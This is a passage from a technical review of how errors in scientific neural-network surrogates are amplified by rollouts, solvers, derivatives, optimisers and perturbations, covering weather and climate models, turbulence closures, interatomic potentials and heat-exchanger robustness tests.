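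In a turbulent flow, small and large scales affect each other, so errors in the small scales spread to the large ones over many steps. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, found that rollouts of about 100–200 days eventually reached physically impossible values. In global weather models, this instability could also come from the poles, where the grid is distorted and energy can build up. But a simplified atmospheric flow without poles became unstable too, which supports spectral bias as the explanation.

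Some remedies give fine patterns more weight during training. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) proposes a penalty on errors in the Fourier transform of the flow's rate of change, because spectral bias affects that rate as well as the flow. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) finds that diffusion models have their own form of spectral bias. Adapting the model to how energy decreases at finer scales made long rollouts of turbulence and ocean currents more stable.

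Spectral bias is probably not the main reason for the missing butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that GenCast has little spectral bias and still lacks the effect. Their Lorenz 96 networks reproduced similar error growth even though they were trained on squared error.

A network that learns fine patterns poorly is not always sensitive to them. Vonich and Hakim note that AI weather models strongly damp small-scale noise in the first step, so fine ripples, which caused large errors in the DeepONet tests, may hardly affect a weather forecast.

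### Training with noisy inputs

Noise injection, a common remedy for unstable rollouts, adds random noise to the training inputs, as jittering does in image reconstruction. *Stable by Construction* (2026) traces its use in learned physical simulators to 2020 work by Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues. The noise imitates the errors that arise in the network's own rollouts, and the target usually stays the same, so the network learns to return to the correct trajectory.

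If the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, the average training loss at a state $x$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G(x+\xi) - S(x)\|^2 \approx \|G(x) - S(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J_G\|_F^2.$$

(This leaves out a curvature term that is small once the network fits the data well.) The last term penalises the network's gain in every direction, including directions in which the training data never vary.

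A linear example shows where the penalty has most effect. Suppose the training inputs have standard deviation $s$ in some direction, independently of the other directions, and the true gain there is $g$. Training with noise then gives a linear network the gain

$$g\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the network keeps 99.99% of the true gain if $s = 1$, half of it if $s = 0.01$, and none if the inputs do not vary in that direction. The lower gain is useful where the true system shrinks small departures. But if the true system amplifies them, as the atmosphere does in convection, the network will respond too little. Errors in reconstructed weather data may have a similar effect, which would fit Selz and Craig's explanation. Rerunning the solver on each noisy input and using the result as the target can avoid this bias, but it adds computation to training.

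The noise added in practice is small. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) uses a standard deviation of 0.0005 on normalised inputs. It omits the noise during the first 10% of training, to let the network learn the basic pattern, and during the last 20%, to let it refine its accuracy. *MeshTok* (2026) uses noise of 1% of the input's size and reports that this partly reduces accumulated error. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) combines noise with other methods, training an oil-reservoir model on its own rollouts and penalising violations of the governing equations.

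*Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) measured how much accuracy networks lose when trained with added noise, using the shallow-water equations, which describe waves in a thin layer of fluid. Networks trained with noise of standard deviation 0.0001 had fairly low errors in very long rollouts. In shorter rollouts, they were less accurate than networks trained without noise, and accuracy fell most for networks that already had physical laws and symmetries built in. Over the first 25 hours, the most accurate network had these constraints and was trained without noise.

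## Amplification by solvers, derivatives and optimisers around the network

Errors grow in a rollout because the network receives its own output, but they can also grow in other software that uses the output. A solver may use a network's prediction as one term of an equation, a simulation may use the slope of the prediction, and a design program may search for the input with the best predicted result. A network error that seems harmless in a test can then make the final answer wrong.

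### A small residual and a large error

Training gives a physics-informed network a small residual, but its users need a small error. For a linear equation $Au = f$, the residual $r$ equals $A\,E(f)$, as in the string example, so the error is

$$E(f) = A^{-1} r.$$

The error is the solution that the equation would have if the residual were the source. This makes the error large near resonance, but it can also do so in a well-behaved equation such as the Poisson equation, $-u'' = f$. Solving this equation multiplies the $n$th sine wave in the source by $1/(n\pi)^2$. If the source is the tenth wave with amplitude 1, the solution has an amplitude of about 0.001. If the network then leaves a residual of 0.01 in the first wave, which is 1% of the source, the error is $0.01/\pi^2$, as large as the solution itself.

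A network can have zero residual inside the interval and still be wrong because it violates a boundary condition. If it satisfies $-u'' = f$ everywhere inside the interval but is 0.1 too high at the left end and correct at the right end, its error is a straight line that falls from 0.1 to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore include the boundary and initial conditions in $A$.

For a nonlinear equation, a small residual guarantees a small error only if the network is already close to the true solution. Huang and colleagues prove that

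$$\|E(a)\| \le \frac{\|r(a)\|}{\beta - L\rho/2},$$

where $\rho$ is a known limit on the error. The number $\beta$ is the smallest factor by which the linearised equation converts a small change in the solution into a change in the residual, and $L$ limits how fast that linearisation varies. The theorem requires $\beta > L\rho$. The equation $u^2 = 1$, with intended solution $u = 1$, illustrates why. Here $\beta$ and $L$ are both 2, so $\rho$ must be below 1. A network that outputs −1 has no residual at all and an error of 2.

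In these examples, the network's output leaves a residual $r$, which the equation amplifies into a larger error in the solution. For a linear problem, running the solver with the residual as its source gives the error at that input. Estimating the smallest singular value $\sigma$ of $A$ takes less computation and gives an upper bound on the error, $\|r\|/\sigma$.

### When the average residual is the wrong thing to minimise

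Most physics-informed training minimises the average squared residual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied this choice for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution is the lowest expected cost that a controller can achieve from each state and time. They measured the residual by

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\int |r|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

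The usual squared loss has $p = 2$. As $p$ increases, the largest residuals count for more.

They proved that, for one such equation with $n$ state variables and any $p$ from 1 to $n/4$, there are smooth functions that satisfy the final-time condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual but an arbitrarily large error. With eight or more state variables, a small squared residual therefore does not bound the error for this equation. A second theorem guarantees that a small residual implies a small error for a class of these equations, provided $p$ grows with the number of variables.

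The Poisson equation in $n$ dimensions is a simpler example of how an average can hide an error. Suppose an approximate solution contains a false bump of height 1 and width $w$. Its second derivatives are about $1/w^2$, but they occupy a volume of only about $w^n$, so the root-mean-square residual is about $w^{n/2-2}$. With $n = 10$ and $w = 0.1$, the residual is about 0.001, although the error at the top of the bump is 1. The theorem is stronger, because the error it describes is large even when integrated over the whole domain.

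In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary training on a control problem with a known solution gave an average relative error of 3.47% with 100 state variables and 6.74% with 250. They then used a gradient search to find the places and times with the largest residuals and trained on those, which reduced the errors to 0.27% and 0.95%. The search changes where training checks the equation and leaves the physical problem unchanged. Raising $p$ alone, with 100 variables, gave errors of 54% at $p = 8$ and 113% at $p = 16$, because losses with large $p$ are hard to minimise. The theorem shows that a function can have small residuals and still be very far from the solution, but the errors of 3–7% suggest that ordinary training did not end at one of the worst such functions.

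### Small stress errors in turbulent flow

Engineers usually calculate the average of a turbulent flow instead of following every eddy. The Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations for the average velocity contain an extra unknown, the Reynolds stress, which represents the momentum that the eddies carry. A closure, which can be a formula or a neural network, supplies this stress, and the solver uses it to calculate the average velocity.

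Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned*, repeated a test from *A methodology to evaluate statistical errors in DNS data* by Thompson, Sampaio and colleagues (2016). They took the Reynolds stresses for flow between two parallel walls from direct numerical simulations, which resolve every eddy, and used them to solve the RANS equations for the velocity. A higher friction Reynolds number in the table means that viscosity is less important.

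| Friction Reynolds number | Average stress error | Largest stress error | Average velocity error | Largest velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.17% | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| 550 | 0.21% | 0.38% | 1.61% | 2.70% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.23% | 2.85% | 5.48% |
| 5,200 | 0.31% | 0.41% | 21.6% | 35.1% |

No network took part in this test, so the amplification comes from the equation and from the way the stress enters it. The balance of forces in the channel explains the numbers. At a distance $y$ from the wall,

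$$\rho\nu\,\frac{dU}{dy} = \tau_w\left(1 - \frac{y}{h}\right) - \tau(y),$$

where $U$ is the average velocity, $\tau$ the Reynolds stress, $\tau_w$ the friction at the wall, $h$ half the channel's width, $\rho$ the density and $\nu$ the viscosity. Away from the wall the two terms on the right almost cancel, and their small difference determines the slope of the velocity. A stress error $\delta\tau$ changes the velocity by

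$$\delta U(y) = -\frac{1}{\rho\nu}\int_0^y \delta\tau\,dy'.$$

If the stress is too high by the same fraction $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the velocity at the centre falls by about $\tfrac12\varepsilon$ times the friction Reynolds number, in units of $\sqrt{\tau_w/\rho}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0031$ and a Reynolds number of 5,200, it falls by 8 units. The true velocity there is about 26 units, so the error is about 30%, close to the 35% in the table. At a Reynolds number of 180, the same calculation with $\varepsilon = 0.0017$ gives an error of less than 1%. The calculation assumes that the stress errors all have the same sign, which happened to be true of the simulation data. Errors of alternating sign would mostly cancel.

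The condition number of the solver's matrix, the standard measure of ill-conditioning, does not reveal this problem. On a uniform grid of $N$ cells it is $4N^2/\pi^2$ at any viscosity, because viscosity multiplies every entry of the matrix equally. Wu and colleagues propose a local condition number, which bounds the velocity error at one place in terms of the stress errors everywhere. In channel flow, it rose from about 1 at the lowest Reynolds number to about 100 at the highest, and was largest near the centre of the channel. It was also around 100 in most of a flow over a row of hills, where nearly identical stresses from three simulations led to clearly different velocities.

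Much of the amplification disappears if the closure supplies part of the stress as an additional viscosity $\nu_t$. The solver adds $\nu_t$ to $\nu$, so it divides the remaining stress error by a much larger number. At a Reynolds number of 5,200, this reduced the velocity error by orders of magnitude. The amplification therefore comes largely from how the closure is coupled to the solver, since nearly the same stress information for the same flow can produce an accurate or inaccurate velocity. But Wu and colleagues calculated $\nu_t$ from the true velocity, which is unavailable in practical use. According to *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026), poor conditioning can persist with this method unless the closure also includes information about the velocity.

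Real networks have larger errors than the simulation data did. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) tested a closure trained on accurate flow states from direct simulations. In use, the closure received less accurate states from a RANS solver, and its stresses were wrong by 50–120%. These errors come from the shift in inputs, which is separate from the conditioning problem, and the equation then amplifies them.

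To separate the solver's error from the network's, *Deep Structured Neural Networks for Turbulence Closure Modelling* (2022) recommends giving the solver a perfect closure term and measuring the velocity error that remains. If that error is large, a better network will not help. Running the solver with the network's predictions then shows what the network adds. In *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026), this second test showed that the learned correction substantially improved the velocity in wind-turbine wakes. The correction was held fixed while the solver ran, so the test did not cover feedback between the correction and the solver.

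### Feedback in a climate model

Feedback can turn a stable model into an unstable one. Climate models are too coarse to resolve individual storms, so a separate component, called a parametrisation, estimates how much the storms heat and moisten the air. If a neural network replaces this component, its output changes the simulated air, which then becomes the network's next input.

A two-variable example shows how little it can take. Let $q$ be the extra moisture in a region and $w$ the extra upward motion, with

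$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -0.5\,q + w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = c\,q - 0.5\,w.$$

Rising air brings in moisture, and moist air produces heating that strengthens the rise. The network's heating determines $c$. Each variable would decay if the other stayed at zero, but together they grow or decay at the rate $\sqrt{c} - 0.5$. If the true value of $c$ is 0.24 and the network's is 0.26, then after 500 time units a disturbance that should have shrunk to less than 1% of its original size has grown 141-fold. A test on fixed inputs would show only that the heating was 8% too strong.

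Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues investigated crashes of this kind in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020). One network, from earlier work by Brenowitz and Bretherton, crashed its atmospheric model after 6 days, and another crashed a different model within 2–15 days. Accuracy in a single column of air did not guarantee stability, because a single column leaves out the winds that connect it to its neighbours.

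Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that the network was strengthening gravity waves, in which buoyancy makes air rise and sink. They calculated the network's Jacobian, combined it with simplified wave equations, and looked for waves that grew. They found many for the network behind the 6-day crash. One, with a wavelength of about 6,300 km, travelled at 44 metres per second and grew 3.6-fold per day, which would be more than 2,000-fold in six days. The researchers think such growth pushes the model towards states outside the training data, where the network's errors cause the final crash.

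When the temperature and humidity of the upper air were removed from the network's inputs, no growing waves travelled faster than about 1 metre per second, and the coupled model became stable. Storms moisten the upper air, so the network had probably learned an effect of rainfall as if it were a cause. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) notes that Brenowitz and Bretherton also trained their network over several time steps, and that the stabilised simulations still drifted.

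The same removal did not stabilise the second network. Brenowitz and colleagues instead averaged its predictions over 128 randomly perturbed copies of each input. With perturbations of up to 15%, no simulation lasted more than 21 days, but with 20% they ran much longer. The wave calculation had predicted a sharp drop in wave growth at about 16%. This agreement is good evidence that the wave calculation can identify an unstable coupling before anyone runs the full model, although it ignores the Earth's rotation and only describes small disturbances.

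Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, show that accuracy on test data can be a weak indicator of stability. Their networks replaced the cloud microphysics in ICON, the part of the climate model that describes how droplets, ice, rain and snow form and change. In this table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the test data that the network explains.

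| Training samples | Network weights | $R^2$ | Time before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 87,500 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |

Networks that scored higher on the test generally lasted longer, but no one could have predicted from scores of 0.67 and 0.74 that one network would fail in five days and the other would run for a decade. Rare outputs were partly responsible. Without a rule to prevent negative amounts of water, simulations crashed within days. The safeguards in the final version typically changed fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a time step, too few to affect an average much.

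Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also behave differently when coupled to a climate model. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which tested designs from a public competition this way, only one of three simulations with one design and training set-up ran to the end. A coupled test therefore needs several trained copies of the network. It also needs a long run, because a short one would miss the crashes that *climt-paraformer* (2026) describes, in which small biases accumulate unnoticed until the model crosses a stability threshold.

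### Forces from a learned energy

A calculation that differentiates a network can amplify its errors without any solver or feedback. In a learned interatomic potential, the force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy,

$$F = -\frac{\partial E_{\text{pot}}}{\partial r},$$

where $r$ is the atom's position. Suppose the learned energy has a false ripple of amplitude $\varepsilon$ and wavelength $\ell$. The force error then has amplitude $2\pi\varepsilon/\ell$, and the error in the stiffness, the next derivative, has amplitude $(2\pi/\ell)^2\varepsilon$.

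If the predicted energy contains a ripple of 0.001 electronvolts (eV) that repeats every 0.1 ångströms (Å), about a tenth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond, the energy error is only 4% of the typical thermal energy at room temperature, but the force error is 0.063 eV/Å and the stiffness error is 3.9 eV/Å². Vibration frequencies depend on the stiffness, so they can be wrong even when the energies are accurate. The error was also larger for derivatives in the control problem of Wang and colleagues. With 100 variables, the ordinary network's relative error was 3.47% for the cost but 11.31% on a measure that also includes the cost's derivatives, which a controller needs to choose its actions.

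Developers usually train potentials on forces as well as energies, which penalises ripples at the training geometries but does not directly constrain the stiffness, or the forces at other geometries. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* that a lower test error does not always lead to better predictions of physical properties. They propose checking whether a potential conserves energy in simulations of moving atoms. Among potentials that pass, test error is a better guide to how well they predict physical properties.

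The check works because exact motion under a force that is the slope of an energy keeps the total energy constant. If $v$ is the velocity and $m$ the mass, the total changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12 mv^2 + E_{\text{pot}}\right) = v\left(m\frac{dv}{dt} + \frac{\partial E_{\text{pot}}}{\partial r}\right) = 0.$$

A molecular dynamics simulation advances in finite time steps, so it conserves energy closely only if the force varies smoothly over each step. Some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, and such forces can do net work on atoms that return to where they started. Either fault shows up as a drift in the total energy. However, a smooth but very inaccurate potential also conserves energy, so the forces still need to be compared with quantum-mechanical calculations.

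The remaining question is at which geometries to compare them. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, search for geometries at which several trained networks disagree. Starting from a known geometry $X$, they adjust a displacement $\delta$ of the atoms to maximise

$$p(X+\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X+\delta).$$

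Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the networks' force predictions, and $p$ is proportional to $e^{-\bar E/kT}$, where $\bar E$ is the networks' average predicted energy and $kT$ is the thermal energy scale. The factor $p$ steers the search away from geometries that would almost never occur. A quantum-mechanical calculation or another trusted method then supplies the correct energy and forces, which can be added to the training data.

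In a simple two-variable test, the energy had two valleys and the initial data covered only one. The networks at first predicted a single valley, but the search led to the second. Choosing displacements at random required more data and still left a final error two to three times as large. The method can miss errors because networks that agree can all be wrong, and because the factor $p$ depends on the energies they predict.

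In this route, differentiation exposes a flaw already present in the network. But a rough derivative is not always harmful. Brenowitz and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of a third network, which had run stably in a climate model for years. At a single atmospheric state, the Jacobian implied growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second. Averaging it over slightly different states removed most of this noise, which suggests that the network responded more smoothly to larger changes.

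### When an optimiser searches the inputs

A designer may use a surrogate to find the wing shape with the least drag or the material with the greatest strength. The optimiser changes the design $x$ to increase the predicted performance $G(x) = S(x) + E(x)$, so it follows the gradient

$$\nabla G = \nabla S + \nabla E.$$

Far from the best design, the true gradient $\nabla S$ is usually much larger than the gradient of the surrogate's error, so the surrogate is helpful. Close to the best design, $\nabla S$ is almost zero, and the optimiser mainly follows the gradient of the error. It then works much like a search for a crafted perturbation, except that it favours errors that make a design look good.

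Suppose a design has 100 variables, and that

$$S = -0.05\sum_i x_i^2, \qquad E = 0.02\sum_i x_i.$$

The best design has every $x_i = 0$. If the variables in the training data are independent with standard deviation 1, the surrogate's root-mean-square test error is 0.2. The optimiser sets every variable to 0.2, well within the range of the training data. The surrogate predicts a performance of +0.2 there, an improvement over $x = 0$, but the true performance is −0.2, a loss of the same size. The error at this design is 0.4, ten times the typical error when each variable is randomly 0.2 or −0.2. The factor of ten comes from the same square-root effect as in the fast gradient sign method.

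The surrogate is still useful in this example, because a typical training design has a performance of −5 and reaching −0.2 is a large gain. The danger is greatest when someone uses the surrogate to refine a design that is already good, because the remaining true improvement may be smaller than the surrogate's error.

An optimiser that picks the highest of many predictions tends to pick one that is too high, even if it doesn't follow a gradient. Suppose 1,000 candidate designs have true performances with standard deviation 0.1, and the surrogate's errors are independent of these and have the same standard deviation. The highest prediction will on average be about 0.46 above the mean. Half of that, about 0.23, is error, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the errors.

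Vonich and Hakim searched for starting states that would improve GraphCast's forecasts, but much of the improvement disappeared when Pangu started from the same states. Pangu has errors of its own, so this is an imperfect test of whether the states were better.

The error starts in the network, and the optimiser favours designs where it occurs, so the average test error does not describe the error in the chosen design. The direct check is to run the reference solver on the starting and proposed designs and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. Running it on several intermediate designs would also show where the two began to differ.

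Sarauer and colleagues tuned their climate model's settings more cautiously. They used a fast statistical emulator only to rule out implausible settings, and the final optimiser ran the climate model itself. Even so, they suspect that the chosen settings partly compensated for an excess of cloud instead of correcting its cause in the learned cloud scheme. After tuning, the learned scheme matched January observations as well as the conventional one did, but its mismatch in July was more than twice as large. The training data had covered only 12 days in January.

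A surrogate's errors can also make an optimiser miss a good design. In the two-valley test of Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, a search for the lowest energy on the first networks would never have found the second valley. Rerunning the solver on the proposed optimum cannot reveal a missed design, so some solver runs have to test designs that the surrogate ranks poorly or about which several surrogates disagree.

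## What tests with crafted, random and realistic perturbations show

Most tests of scientific networks compare crafted perturbations with random ones of the same size. The crafted ones usually cause larger measured errors, but few of these tests rerun the reference solver on the perturbed inputs, so the measured errors often include correct physical responses to the perturbation as well as the network's mistakes.

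The first such test on neural operators, by Adesoji and Chen, had this difficulty. In two problems, they used stored solutions instead of rerunning the solver, and the error grew faster than the perturbation. In the third, they reran the solver, and the error grew more slowly than the perturbation. They note that a perturbed input could be very different from the nearest stored input, so using stored solutions may explain part of the faster growth.

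### Five scientific fields

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how small input changes affect networks from five fields. The journal version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026 with the same 17 authors and five fields. The 2024 version called sensitivity to such changes a general characteristic of AI systems. The journal version still reports it in every field, but adds that the way networks fail varies by field. The details below come from the 2024 version.

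| Network | Input change | Random changes | FGSM | Reference rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (weather) | About 5%, at every forecast step | Little effect | Larger errors, false wind patterns | No |
| DeePMD-kit (methane) | About 1% of the coordinates | Errors in energy and force | Larger errors | Yes |
| NNfoil-C (airfoil pressure) | 3% of the surface coordinates | Error generally below 10% | Almost always above 10%, up to 20% | No |
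| Quark-matter model | Temperature shifted by 0.005 or 0.01 GeV | Usually smaller errors than FGSM, but larger at 0.24 GeV | Usually larger errors | Not stated |

The methane test is the fairest of these because Zhang and colleagues repeated the quantum-mechanical calculation for each changed molecule. They trained the network on 160 atomic arrangements and tested it on 40 others. The 1% figure understates the size of the change, and it depends on the choice of coordinate origin, which has no physical meaning. Each coordinate changed by 0.05. If the unit is the ångström, as is usual for this software, each atom moved by 0.087 Å, or 8% of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond.

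The FourCastNet test compared ten forecasts from different times in 2018 with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The network received a new perturbation at every six-hour step, so the test does not show how a single error in the starting state would grow. It also does not show how a physics-based model would have responded to the same changes.

In the airfoil test, the perturbation moved the points at which the network predicts pressure but left the wing's shape unchanged. The true pressure varies from place to place, so even an exact solution would give different values at the moved points. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the pressure at the original points, so the error they measured includes this difference.

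The quark-matter test may have a similar problem. Quark matter's pressure rises at least as fast as the fourth power of its temperature, so heating it from 0.24 to 0.25 GeV raises the true pressure by 18% or more. The study compares the network's prediction with the "true pressure" but does not specify the temperature used to calculate it.

The fifth network helps a mobile phone choose among 16 antenna beams after measuring only three. The original reference is appropriate here because disturbing a measurement does not change which beam is best. A crafted change of about 5% cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, removing the network's advantage over the conventional method.

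### Four heat-exchanger surrogates

In their heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues looked for perturbations that change only a few inputs. The four surrogate networks take 102 numbers as input: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 positions. They predict the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, with reported test errors of 1.3–1.5%.

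For each of 310 test inputs, a search chose up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 numbers and replaced them with values within one standard deviation of the training mean. The search kept a population of candidate changes and repeatedly combined the most harmful ones, without using gradients. It succeeded if it changed the network's prediction by more than 30%.

| Network | One input, search | Three inputs, search | Three inputs, random | Ten inputs, search |
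|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 0.3% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 0% | 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 1.9% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% | 100% |

With three inputs, the search could try up to 18,000 changes per test case, while the random test tried 50. Random changes had low success rates, but changing three inputs at random still moved S-DeepONet's output by 16% on average.

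No single search method was best for every network, so a network that withstands one method may still fail under another. In a smaller comparison with three inputs, PGD succeeded against S-DeepONet in 6% of cases, while the gradient-free search succeeded in 94%. Against NOMAD with ten inputs, PGD succeeded in 82% of cases and the gradient-free search in 66%.

### How many inputs a network depends on

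To explain the differences between the networks, Roy and colleagues measured how evenly each one's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. Let $s_i$ be the length of column $i$ of the network's Jacobian, which is the change in the whole output per unit change in input $i$. The effective perturbation dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when only one input affects the output, to 102, when all 102 inputs affect it equally. The sensitivity to the most influential input is at least $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ of the overall sensitivity $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. This minimum is 48% when $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 4.35, but only 18% when it is 32.

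Roy and colleagues report $d_{\text{eff}}$ and the average column length. The overall sensitivity equals 102 times the average column length divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

| Network | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Average column length | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |

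S-DeepONet, MIMONet and NOMAD have almost the same overall sensitivity, but in S-DeepONet it is concentrated in about four inputs, so three well-chosen changes can exploit most of it. In MIMONet and NOMAD, it is spread over about 30 inputs, so the success rate rises more gradually as the search changes more of them.

POD-DeepONet depends on essentially one input, whose column has a length of about 0.03, more than ten times MIMONet's average. Roy and colleagues attribute POD-DeepONet's moderate success rates partly to its low average column length, but that average is low because it includes the other 101 inputs, which have almost no effect. Consistent with this, POD-DeepONet had the highest success rate when the search changed one input, and changing more inputs raised the rate only slightly.

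They also credit its output layer, which builds each field from only 32 fixed patterns. But an error can still be large if the network predicts large coefficients for these patterns.

The true solution may also depend mainly on one input, so a low $d_{\text{eff}}$ alone does not indicate a fault. Detecting a fault would require calculating $d_{\text{eff}}$ for the error operator.

### How much of the response was physical

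The 30% threshold applies to the change from the network's original prediction, including any change that is a correct response to the new input. The search could raise the inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, an increase of 19% and almost three standard deviations. This would also change the true flow, because the pressure drop along a channel rises at least in proportion to the velocity. Most of the successful single-input changes altered an inlet condition, so some of the responses counted in the first column of success rates were probably correct.

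Changing only three inputs still made a large total change to the input. For S-DeepONet, these changes altered the output by about the same relative amount as the input on average, whereas successful single-input changes were amplified 7.5-fold.

For the heat readings, there is stronger evidence of excess sensitivity. Roy and colleagues describe every heating profile as

$$q(z) = q_{\max}\sin(\pi z/H),$$

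where $z$ is the position along a channel of length $H$, and $q_{\max}$ varies from 8 to 20 kilowatts per square metre. A single number thus determines all 100 readings. (The published average heating, 12.6, does not match the 8.9 that this formula implies, so the actual profiles may differ somewhat.) Changing one reading breaks the sine shape and moves the input in a direction that is missing from the training data. At positions where the training values are always close to zero, the search could insert values of 6.3 or more, although Roy and colleagues describe their perturbed inputs as lying within the range of the training data.

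Changing three heat readings should have little effect on the true flow. For a profile of average strength, it changes the total heat by at most about 6%. Even large changes in heating had little effect on the flows in this data set, since POD-DeepONet's output barely depended on the heat readings and its test error was still nearly the same as the other networks'. Yet about half of the successful three-input changes to S-DeepONet altered only heat readings, and these changed its output by 43% on average, most of which is very likely error.

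Testing each perturbation on the other networks helps determine whether a response is physical, because a physical response should appear in every accurate network. Single-input changes made for S-DeepONet pushed it past the 30% threshold in 83% of cases, but pushed the other three networks past it in only 2–6%. Changes made for MIMONet and NOMAD affected the other networks at least as often as the intended one, so those responses may be partly physical.

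The reported rise from a 1.5% test error to errors of 37–63% may also compare errors measured on different scales. Training pressures ranged from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a spread of 4%, but successful searches changed the output pressure by 51–73% on average. Changes that large make sense only if the outputs were rescaled to between −1 and 1. On that scale, the networks' mean squared validation error of 0.012–0.014 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11, or at least 11% of the output's size. The error may therefore have increased several-fold rather than the reported 25- to 42-fold.

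*Beyond Uniform Sampling* gives yet another baseline, describing the networks in the earlier study as having clean errors below $10^{-5}$. It assumes that the solver's answer barely changes under the perturbations. Roy and colleagues offer a theorem that an accurate surrogate must inherit the sensitivity of the true solution. The theorem assumes that the network's values and derivatives both approach the correct ones. Under that assumption the excess sensitivity disappears, so the theorem cannot explain a large network response where the solver's response is small.

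Rerunning the solver on the perturbed inputs would show how much of each response is physical. One simulation took 45–90 minutes, so checking 20 inputs would take 15–30 hours on a single machine.

### Measurement noise and faulty sensors

Ordinary sensor noise is usually much less harmful than a crafted perturbation. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added independent noise to every grid value at the start of an 84-hour forecast. They set the noise as a percentage of each variable's standard deviation and ran the forecast 30 times at each level. With noise of up to 10%, the predicted track stayed close to the real one. It drifted away at 20% and above, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction.

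Stability of this kind does not guarantee accuracy. The network underestimated the storm's strength at every noise level, including zero. When Lizerbram and colleagues gave it completely random starting values, it still produced smooth, plausible-looking weather within a few steps. A network that smooths its input heavily can be insensitive to noise but lose real information.

Other networks have tolerated noise for similar reasons:

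- *Neural operators solve inverse problems for constitutive model discovery* (2026) infers how a material behaves from its measured displacements. In one representative case, realistic noise caused only minor changes in the result. The paper attributes this to the network's first layer, which describes the displacements with a set of predefined patterns.
- *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) added noise to the boundary values of a Poisson problem. In one set-up, where the inputs inside the domain were free of noise, the loss of accuracy was almost negligible up to a noise level of 2%. This percentage compares squared sizes, so the noise was about 14% as large as the signal.

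Noise can do more harm when a network solves an inverse problem, which means inferring a cause from measurements. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) found that the networks with the lowest errors on clean data lost accuracy fastest as noise increased. Networks that predict a range of possible causes were less accurate on clean data but more stable. Image reconstruction has a similar trade-off between accuracy and stability. Some of the sensitivity may come from the inverse problem itself.

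A faulty sensor changes one reading by a large amount instead of changing all of them slightly. The random single-input changes in the heat-exchanger study roughly model this. On average, they moved the output by 5–6% in three networks and 11% in S-DeepONet. Output changes above 30% occurred in at most 0.6% of test cases. The replacement values stayed within the normal range, but a faulty sensor can also report values far outside it, which this test did not cover.

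### Calibration drift and inputs from another source

A badly calibrated instrument gives readings that are consistently too high or too low. Averaging over neighbouring points removes much of the independent noise but leaves a shared shift unchanged, so a small bias can matter more than larger noise.

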